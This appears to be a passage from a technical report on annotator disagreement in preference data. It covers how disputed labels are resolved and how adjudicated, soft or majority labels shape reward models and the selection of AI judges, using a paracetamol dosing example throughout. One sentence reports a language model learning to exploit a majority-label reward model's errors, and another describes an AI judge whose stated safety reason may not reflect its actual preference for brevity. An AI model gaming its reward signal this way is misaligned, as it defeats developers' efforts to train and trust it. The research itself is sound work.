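Groups were less likely to agree when members blamed the dispute on personal taste, vague definitions or conflicting evidence. In the researchers' model, the odds of resolving a dispute were nearly nine times lower when every member blamed taste than when none did. That fits the idea that discussion doesn't resolve differences in values. But the workers gave these explanations after the discussion, and a group that had failed to agree may have concluded that the question must be subjective. The researchers also expected disputes about sarcasm to be harder to resolve than disputes about where someone had lived, but found no significant difference.

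Groups were more likely to agree when one member wrote much more than another. That person may have noticed something and explained it to the rest, or the others may have given in. Workers who were unsure had a reason to give in, because the researchers offered a bonus for each case on which the whole group chose the correct answer.

Discussion can correct mistakes. *Cicero* (2019), which describes a system for live argument between crowd workers, reports a gain of 16.7 percentage points in individual accuracy on a task about the relations that sentences express, compared with 6.8 points for earlier systems that let workers argue less freely. The task had an answer key, which showed that workers were moving towards the right answer. Preference labels usually have no such key, so agreement alone can seem like stronger evidence than it is.

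In *Expert Disagreement in Sequential Labeling*, Schaekermann, Law and colleagues had three sleep technologists assign a sleep stage to each of 1,920 half-minute recordings and then discuss 30 of the recordings on which they had disagreed. The technologists had unlimited time and could declare any case irresolvable, but they reached a unanimous decision on all 30. Two technologists' original labels matched these decisions with kappas of 0.63 and 0.50, while the third's had a kappa of 0.02, about what chance would give.

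The third technologist may have been wrong in most of these cases and admitted it, or may have been easier to persuade. All three pairs of technologists agreed about equally well across the whole set (0.68 to 0.71), so nothing in the other recordings suggests that the third was a poor scorer. Some disputes had ordinary causes that discussion can settle, such as experts viewing the signal at different scales. But Schaekermann and colleagues also suspect that in some recordings the brain was between two stages, so neither label fitted properly; the technologists were unanimous about those cases too.

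A developer can make giving in easier to spot by asking anyone who changes their mind to name what changed it. Someone else can check a reason like "The leaflet says eight tablets", but not one like "The others made good points". Stubbornness is harder to detect, because a person who clings to a false belief looks just like a person with different values until somebody checks the belief.

Some disputes require more information before discussion. Physicians marking HealthBench, for instance, disagreed about twice as often when the prompt left out information they needed. Chen and Zhang (2023) measure ambiguity separately from disagreement. They add context to the ambiguous items and send the ones with more disagreement to a discussion, which also produces new guidelines. Kraus and Kroll recommend a small pilot to find out whether disagreements come from mistakes, unclear instructions, or annotators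 having to rely on personal judgment.

### Asking the same person again

The simplest test is to give the annotator the same pair later, without showing their earlier choice. They should repeat a choice that reflects a real preference and usually correct a momentary slip. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people favoured the same response after three days only 68% of the time. If everyone has a settled preference and departs from it at random, the earlier formula linking agreement to accuracy implies that they do so 20% of the time.

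At that rate of self-contradiction, two people with exactly the same preferences would also disagree 32% of the time. The sample was small and the rate will vary with the task, but it gives the developer a baseline to subtract from the disagreement between annotators. If two annotators disagree on 35% of pairs and each contradicts themselves on 32%, there is hardly any evidence that they want different things. If each contradicts themselves on only 5%, most of the disagreement needs another explanation.

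A consistent choice may have an explanation other than values. Someone who wrongly believes that the limit is twelve tablets will make the same choice every time, and so will an AI judge with a steady bias towards short answers. Someone who likes both answers equally may switch without having made a mistake. Repetition is therefore useful for separating stable choices from unstable ones, but the developer still can't use it alone to tell mistakes from differences in values. A person may also remember the pair and repeat their earlier choice to seem consistent, so a longer gap is better, unless their opinion changes in the meantime.

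Repeated judgments are more informative across many items than on a single one. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) uses the two rounds of VariErr to estimate how difficult each item is and which differences between annotators persist. For a preference dataset, the same approach could show that one annotator consistently favours short answers and another is erratic, but neither finding would settle a particular dispute.

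### Sorting the paracetamol dispute

None of these tests is conclusive alone, but together they can sort many disputes into mistakes and differences in values. In the paracetamol example, the annotator prefers the long answer and the AI judge prefers the short one. The developer first asks each for a reason, before either sees the other's choice. If the annotator writes "it warns about bladder control" and the judge writes "the other answer gives an unsafe dose", both statements are true and there is nothing to correct yet. The developer can't tell from the annotator's reason whether the annotator noticed the dose.

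Next, the developer settles the dose with a source that neither side wrote, such as the packet leaflet. The developer shows it to the annotator without mentioning the judge, so that the annotator responds to the leaflet and not to a confident machine, and then asks which answer they prefer now. Later, the developer changes "twelve" to "eight" in the long answer, leaves everything else alone, and asks once more. The two answers together say more than either does alone:

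| Choice after reading the leaflet | Choice once the long answer says eight | Likely explanation of the original choice |
|---|---|---|
| Short | Long | The annotator values the warning but had missed the wrong dose: a correctness error |
| Long | Long | The annotator puts the warning above the dose, or doubts the leaflet: perhaps a value disagreement |
| Short | Short | The original choice was a slip, or the annotator is now choosing what they think the developer wants |
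| Long | Short | The annotator is answering carelessly |

The last row checks whether the annotator was paying attention. Correcting the dose can only improve the long answer, so nobody who preferred it with the wrong dose should reject it with the right one. In the second row, the developer should ask what the annotator thinks would happen to someone who took twelve tablets. If the answer is "nothing much", the annotator has accepted the limit but has another false belief about the danger of exceeding it. The developer should correct that too before calling the dispute a difference in values.

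The AI judge needs the same test, because it may have chosen the better answer for a bad reason. The developer shows the judge the edited pair in both orders. If the judge switches to the long answer, the dose probably did drive its original choice. If it still picks the short answer, it may prefer brevity, and the safety reason it gave may have had little effect on its choice. In that case, the annotator's original label was a mistake about the dose, but the judge would have disagreed with the annotator even without that mistake.

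Doing this for every disputed pair is too much work, but a developer could do it for a random sample, to estimate what share of disputes disappears once people have the facts, and for any pair where a wrong label would be dangerous.

### When the error is small

The paracetamol dispute is easy to classify because a leaflet gives the limit and twelve tablets is far above it. Suppose instead that the long answer gives the right daily limit but tells the reader to wait three hours between doses instead of four. Everyone can agree that this is wrong, but they may still disagree about whether the error outweighs the warning about bladder control. That disagreement is partly factual, because it depends on how many people the shorter gap would harm.

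A pharmacist can help with that part. Suppose that after hearing the pharmacist, both sides accept that the wrong interval would seriously harm one reader in 100,000, and that the warning would get one reader in 100,000 to hospital in time. One of them may still think that a chatbot should above all avoid causing harm, while the other counts a person harmed and a person saved equally. No further fact about paracetamol would resolve that disagreement. If they had given different estimates of the harm, they would still have a factual dispute, even if nobody has the data to settle it. A developer should record that as an open factual question, because calling it a difference in values would suggest that better evidence couldn't help.

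The developer could separate beliefs about risk from attitudes to it by varying the size of the error. It could show versions of the long answer with limits of nine, ten and twelve tablets, and note where each person switches to preferring the short answer. Two people who switch at different points may think the doses carry different risks, or they may accept different amounts of risk. To help tell which, the developer could ask each person how many readers in 10,000 they expect each version to harm. It should ask this before showing the full answers, because people who already like the long answer may persuade themselves that its error is harmless.

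People can also disagree about acceptable risk when neither answer contains an error. Some would want every answer about paracetamol to tell readers with liver disease to ask a doctor first, and others would find that tiresome for the majority who don't need it. Part of the dispute is about facts, such as how many users have liver disease and how many stop reading when an answer gets longer. A developer could measure both, and the results might favor one side clearly enough to settle the dispute. If they don't, somebody still has to decide how many readers it is acceptable to bore with a warning they don't need in order to protect one who does.

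## What settled labels do to reward models and judge evaluations

A developer has to decide whether to train on a disputed pair even if it doesn't know what the dispute was about. Suppose five annotators split 3–2 for the longer of two answers. The developer can replace their votes with an adjudicator's label, drop the pair, keep all five votes as separate examples, or train on a soft label of 60%. The choice affects how much higher the reward model scores the longer answer, and a similar choice affects which AI judge scores best in a test.

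### The gap each label asks for

The standard training loss comes from the Bradley–Terry model, in which a response that scores d points more than another wins with probability σ(d). If a share q of annotators prefer the long answer, the average loss for that pair is

L(d) = −q log σ(d) − (1 − q) log(1 − σ(d))

When q is 1, this is the loss for a pair with a single winner. The slope of L is σ(d) − q, so the loss is lowest where σ(d) = q. Solving for d gives

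d = log(q / (1 − q))

The score gap that minimizes the loss is 0.41 when 60% prefer the long answer and 1.10 when 75% do. At 100%, no gap minimizes the loss, because the loss keeps falling as the gap widens. An adjudicator who turns 60% into 100% therefore removes any limit on how far apart training on this pair can push the scores.

| Treatment of the 3–2 pair | What enters training | Best difference for this pair alone |
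|---|---|---|
| Replace with the adjudicator's label | One win for the long answer | No limit |
| Drop | Nothing | Left to other pairs |
| Keep every vote | Three wins and two losses | 0.41 |
| Soft label | A 60% win | 0.41 |

Training on every vote separately has the same target as training on the soft label, because the five losses add up to five times the soft-label loss. The pair therefore counts five times as much, unless the developer divides by the number of votes. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) treats one annotator's label as a random draw from the population's preferences, and in that idealised setting even a single vote is useful. An adjudicator's label is not a random draw, because the developer chose the adjudicator to avoid depending on whoever happened to be asked.

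An adjudicated label helps if the adjudicator has found an error. If three annotators missed the twelve tablets, the soft label of 60% teaches the reward model to prefer a dangerous answer, though less strongly than a majority label would. The pharmacist's label reverses the preference and trains the model to score the two answers far apart. But if both answers give the right dose and three annotators simply like sympathy, an adjudicated label trains the model to be more certain than the annotators' votes justify.

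### What other pairs change

In practice the scores stay finite, because developers stop training early and may penalise large scores. If the developer adds a penalty of 0.05d² to the loss, the score difference that minimises the loss is about 1.63 for the settled label and 0.29 for the soft one. The penalty keeps both differences finite, but the settled label's is still more than five times as large.

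A reward model also can't fit each pair separately, because it must score similar responses similarly. Suppose 1,000 pairs of safe answers differ only in warmth, and 60% of people prefer the warmer answer in each pair. If the developer asks one random annotator about each pair, the warmer answer wins about 600 times, and the gap between the two answers' scores settles near 0.41 without any soft labels. If a new panel of five decides each pair by majority, the warmer answer wins about 68% of the time and the gap grows to 0.77. If one expert who likes warmth decides all 1,000 pairs, only regularisation limits the gap. An adjudicator with a consistent taste therefore distorts the scores more than an erratic one.

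Reinforcement learning can then exaggerate a small gap in reward. Training usually includes a penalty, with weight β, that keeps the language model close to its starting point. Ideal training then multiplies the odds of one response over another by e^(d/β), where d is the difference in their rewards. If β is 0.1, a difference of 0.41 multiplies the odds by about 58, so a model that was equally likely to give either answer would end up giving the more popular one 98% of the time. Even if a soft label preserves a 60–40 split in the reward model, the chatbot may not reproduce it.

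### One score for two groups

Suppose 60% of users prefer the warm answer nine times out of ten, and the other 40% prefer the blunt one just as often. The warm answer then wins 58% of comparisons, so a reward model trained on all of them would score it 0.32 higher than the blunt one. A model trained only on the first group would learn a difference of 2.20, and one trained only on the second would learn −2.20. The combined difference fits neither group and is the same as a population of nearly indifferent people would produce.

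*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues that a reward model trained on aggregated preferences can't distinguish unanimous pairs from evenly split ones. This is a fair criticism of majority labels. Soft labels give the two kinds of pair different targets, although Zhang and colleagues found that reward models remained about as decisive on divided pairs even when trained on every vote. Even with perfect training, soft labels can't distinguish two opposed groups from people who barely prefer either response. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) found something similar in language models' own preferences, where two models could have similar overall rankings even though some of their underlying rankings disagreed.

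A developer who knows which group a user belongs to could train the reward model to give a separate score for each group. Otherwise, the model can predict the spread of scores as well as their average, as Zhang and colleagues' model does. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows that preferences alone can't determine both numbers. If the average difference between two responses' scores is 0.5, with a standard deviation of 1, the first response wins 69% of the time. Doubling both numbers gives the same 69%, so no number of comparisons can distinguish the two cases.

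Their solution is to also ask whether each response clears a low bar for quality and whether it clears a high one. Suppose the bars are at 0 and 2, and a response clears the low one in 84% of judgments and the high one in 16%. The low bar must then be one standard deviation below the average and the high bar one above it, so the average and the standard deviation are both 1.

A developer who knows the spread can favour responses that score well even on a pessimistic estimate. Fang and colleagues found that choosing responses this way gave better results, as scored by another reward model. But they took their answers about the two bars from existing reward models and AI judges, so some of the improvement may come from copying a stronger model's preferences.

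### Curating 40 million pairs

The best-known evidence that cleaning labels helps is Skywork-Reward-V2, for which Liu and colleagues gathered 40 million preference pairs. In the first stage, people verified a small set of labels, and language models labelled a larger set after seeing similar pairs that people had verified. The researchers trained a reward model on the larger set, tested it on the human-verified pairs, and collected more pairs like the ones it got wrong for labelling. They repeated this eight times and accumulated about a million pairs. In the second stage, they used the resulting reward models and the language models to filter the rest automatically.

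A reward model with 8 billion parameters trained on the remaining 26 million pairs averaged 85.8 across seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open model, which was almost nine times as large. In an early version of the data, adding 12 million uncurated pairs to the small starting set did not produce a better model.

The researchers also tested parts of the first round separately. Having language models curate the data without human examples raised the average score by only 0.1 points, which could be chance. Human curation raised it by 2.3 points over the starting model. Showing the language models similar human-verified pairs improved on plain model labelling by 0.9 points. The models dated from 2025 or earlier, and current ones might do better without help. Still, human verification improved the score much more than unaided model curation did, and the earlier comparison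 of annotation methods suggests that this depended on giving people guidance and tools.

Liu and colleagues also reversed labels that their pipeline had rejected. Adding these pairs to the 26 million raised the average from 85.8 to 88.6, so at least some discarded pairs contained useful information once a person or model had corrected the label.

The gains show that careful curation can produce a better reward model, but not how much an expert's verdict on a disputed pair adds. The pipeline changed which pairs stayed in the data as well as their labels, and the reversed pairs also made the dataset larger.

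### Reverse the label or remove the pair?

A more direct comparison comes from Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, who tested 13 ways of cleaning preference data on four datasets. In one method, six public reward models voted on each pair, and the researchers flagged the pair if more than half of them preferred the response that the label had rejected. They then either reversed the flagged labels or removed the flagged pairs, and trained Llama 3 8B on each version with direct preference optimisation. A separate reward model scored the trained models' responses:

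| Dataset | No cleaning | Flagged labels reversed | Flagged pairs removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-HH | 6.001 | 7.010 | 7.287 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.109 | 4.028 | 4.253 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.318 | 3.179 | 8.478 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.509 | 5.458 | 6.834 |

Removing the flagged pairs did best on all four datasets, and reversing their labels did worse than no cleaning on three of them. Yeh and Li looked at 50 flagged pairs from HelpSteer2 to find out why. Many had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request for product descriptions with no product information. Reversing the label can't fix a poor prompt, and some of the original labels were already correct.

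The results are also unstable. On PKU-SafeRLHF, removing only the most suspect pairs, those that all six reward models voted against, lowered the score to 3.273, while removing a larger set that included them raised it to 8.478. It is hard to see why the first change would halve the score and the second improve it by a third, so some of the differences in the table may come from chance in training. Yeh and Li also used reward models both to clean the data and to score the results, which favours a cleaning method that passes on the preferences those models share. They acknowledge that they had no ground truth for the labels.

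*RLTHF* (2025) reports the opposite result for reversal. Its researchers trained a reward model on human labels and reversed every label the model disagreed with, which was 25% of Anthropic's dataset and 20% of a dataset of summaries. Language models trained on the reversed labels improved more than those trained on the originals. Yeh and Li tried a similar procedure on the Anthropic data and scored 5.248, against 6.001 with no cleaning. The two studies used different measures and different ways of selecting labels to reverse, so it isn't clear which result would hold elsewhere.

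### Majority labels against soft labels

Fang and colleagues compared two of the other treatments by training reward models on the same pairs with either majority labels or soft labels. The models below use Llama 3.2 3B and were trained on MultiPref or HelpSteer3, a successor to HelpSteer2. RewardBench contains pairs on chat, safety and reasoning, and PPE-P contains real human preferences. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, so lower is better. A model that always predicted 50% would score 0.25.

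| Training data | Test | Accuracy, soft | Accuracy, majority | Brier, soft | Brier, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | RewardBench | 71.7% | 75.9% | 0.209 | 0.194 |
| MultiPref | PPE-P | 59.3% | 57.1% | 0.236 | 0.295 |
| HelpSteer3 | RewardBench | 79.4% | 77.7% | 0.169 | 0.178 |
| HelpSteer3 | PPE-P | 60.9% | 60.3% | 0.267 | 0.285 |

Models trained on MultiPref did better on RewardBench with majority labels than with soft labels, but soft labels did better in the other three rows. On PPE-P, the differences in accuracy are small, but the majority-label models were more overconfident. Both majority-label Brier scores and one of the soft-label scores are worse than the score from always predicting 50%.

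The majority-label and soft-label reward models, both trained on MultiPref, did about equally well at picking the best of several finished responses. They differed more when the researchers used them to train a language model. With the majority-label reward model, responses soon got worse because the language model learned to exploit the reward model's errors. The soft-label reward model held up better. This was a single experiment with a small language model, and another reward model served as the final judge. The result gives some support to a hypothesis in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), a study of hate speech labels, that majority labels make reward models most overconfident where people disagree.

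*ResponseRank* (2025) tried using annotators' agreement as soft labels, but reports that such labels can be difficult to use effectively. One reason may be that small panels give a poor estimate of how opinion is split. If 75% of people prefer a response, all four annotators on a panel will choose it 32% of the time, which makes the soft label 100%.

Few experiments isolate adjudication, and none of these compares all four treatments on the same disputed pairs with a human expert adjudicating. A fairly simple experiment could do this. A developer could take 10,000 pairs, of which 2,000 are disputed, and train the same reward model on four versions of the data, one for each treatment. A fifth version, with 2,000 random pairs removed, would show how much of the effect of dropping disputed pairs comes from having less data.

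If the expert who settled the training labels also labelled the held-out test pairs, the adjudicated version would have an advantage, because its reward model would have learned that expert's taste. The test should instead include pairs with independently verified answers, to measure correctness, and pairs with many users' votes, to measure how well each version predicts preferences. The version that best identifies correct answers might well not be the one that best predicts users' votes.

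### What leaves with the dropped pairs

Dropping disputed pairs avoids having to decide who is right, but the remaining pairs are no longer a fair sample. In the earlier invented example, a quarter of the pairs are misleading, and on those the annotators are right only 10% of the time and the AI judge 90%. Out of 1,000 pairs, they disagree on 135 easy pairs and 205 misleading ones. Dropping these leaves 660 pairs, of which only 45 are misleading.

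About half of the labels on those 45 surviving pairs are wrong, because with these numbers the annotator and the judge are as likely to both be wrong about a misleading pair as to both be right. The whole set still looks clean, with about 30 errors in 660 pairs. A perfect expert who settled the disputes instead would leave the same 30 errors but add 340 correct labels, including 205 on pairs that mislead people. A reward model needs examples like those to learn that a kind, thorough answer with a dangerous dose should lose.

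The effect is different for disputes about taste. If the developer drops pairs on which people disagree about warmth, the training data will contain little direct evidence of that disagreement. The reward model will still have to score warm and blunt answers, using what it learned from other pairs. If warm answers usually won in those pairs because they were also more accurate, the model may come to reward warmth itself.

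Some pairs are worth removing, such as those where both responses recommend something harmful. But a vague prompt isn't always bad data, because real users also greet chatbots and ask unclear questions. Yeh and Li suggest that removing 20% to 30% of the data works best, but their results vary. With one method on UltraFeedback, the reward score was lower than with the uncleaned data at every removal level from 10% to 40%. A less drastic option is to keep doubtful pairs but give them less weight. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) reports success with weighting on real human preference data.

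### When several answers are acceptable

Developers also use gold labels to choose an AI judge. They collect human ratings for a set of test items, combine them into one label per item, and pick the judge that matches these labels most often. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, argue that this method can select the wrong judge, because raters must choose one answer even when they find more than one reasonable.

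Suppose 60 of 100 raters choose the warm answer in a pair and 40 choose the blunt one. Perhaps each rater finds only their chosen answer acceptable, so at least 40 would object to whichever answer a judge picks. Or perhaps all 100 find both answers acceptable and 60 lean towards the warm one when they have to choose, so nobody would object to either pick. Both cases produce the same votes and the same soft label of 60%, however many people vote.

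Guerdan and colleagues therefore let raters give a "response set" of every rating they considered reasonable. They compared this with the standard method on 11 rating tasks, using nine commercial language models as judges. The standard method selected judges that performed up to 31% worse than those selected with response sets. The typical loss was smaller, and losses should be smaller where the criteria leave little room for interpretation.

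Much of the trouble arises because humans and language models break ties differently. Suppose a test set has 100 pairs, of which 50 have one acceptable winner and 50 have two. Raters who must choose a winner for each tied pair pick the long answer 40 times, and their choices become the gold labels. Judge A is right on 40 of the clear pairs and always picks the long answer on the tied ones, so it matches 80 gold labels. Judge B is right on 48 of the clear pairs but always picks the short answer on the tied ones, so it matches only 58.

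| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on the 50 clear pairs | 40 | 48 |
| Matches the gold label on the other 50 | 40 | 10 |
| Score against gold labels | 80% | 58% |
| Picks an acceptable answer on the other 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Score against sets of acceptable answers | 90% | 98% |

Judge A scored 22 points higher than judge B against the gold labels, but 8 points lower against the sets of acceptable answers. A's lead came entirely from pairs where the raters would have accepted either answer, because A shared their preference for long answers. On pairs where one answer was unacceptable, A made five times as many mistakes as B. A developer who used the gold labels to choose a judge for catching dangerous doses would have picked the wrong one.

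Whether B is the better judge depends on what the judge is used for. A's bias towards long answers is useful for predicting which answer people will pick when they must pick one, and a score that ignores this bias loses information. If the judge is used to reject unacceptable answers, the bias is irrelevant.

Response sets also have weaknesses. A rater who wants to finish quickly can accept every response, and if all raters did this, every judge would score 100%. A rater who hasn't noticed the twelve tablets may sincerely accept both paracetamol answers. The developer should therefore check the facts before asking raters which answers are acceptable, and include some pairs with a known error to catch raters who accept anything.

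Developers can also check whether the ranking of judges stays the same when the raters change. *STABLEVAL* (2026) tests its evaluation method on subsets of the annotators, and compares its scores with those from majority votes and from Dawid and Skene's model. If two judges swap ranks whenever a few raters are removed, the developer has little reason to prefer the one currently ranked higher.

With response sets, a pharmacist can accept more than one answer. They would accept only the short answer in the original paracetamol pair, but could accept either if the long answer were changed to say eight tablets. A judge that picks the long answer in both versions should lose a point only on the first.
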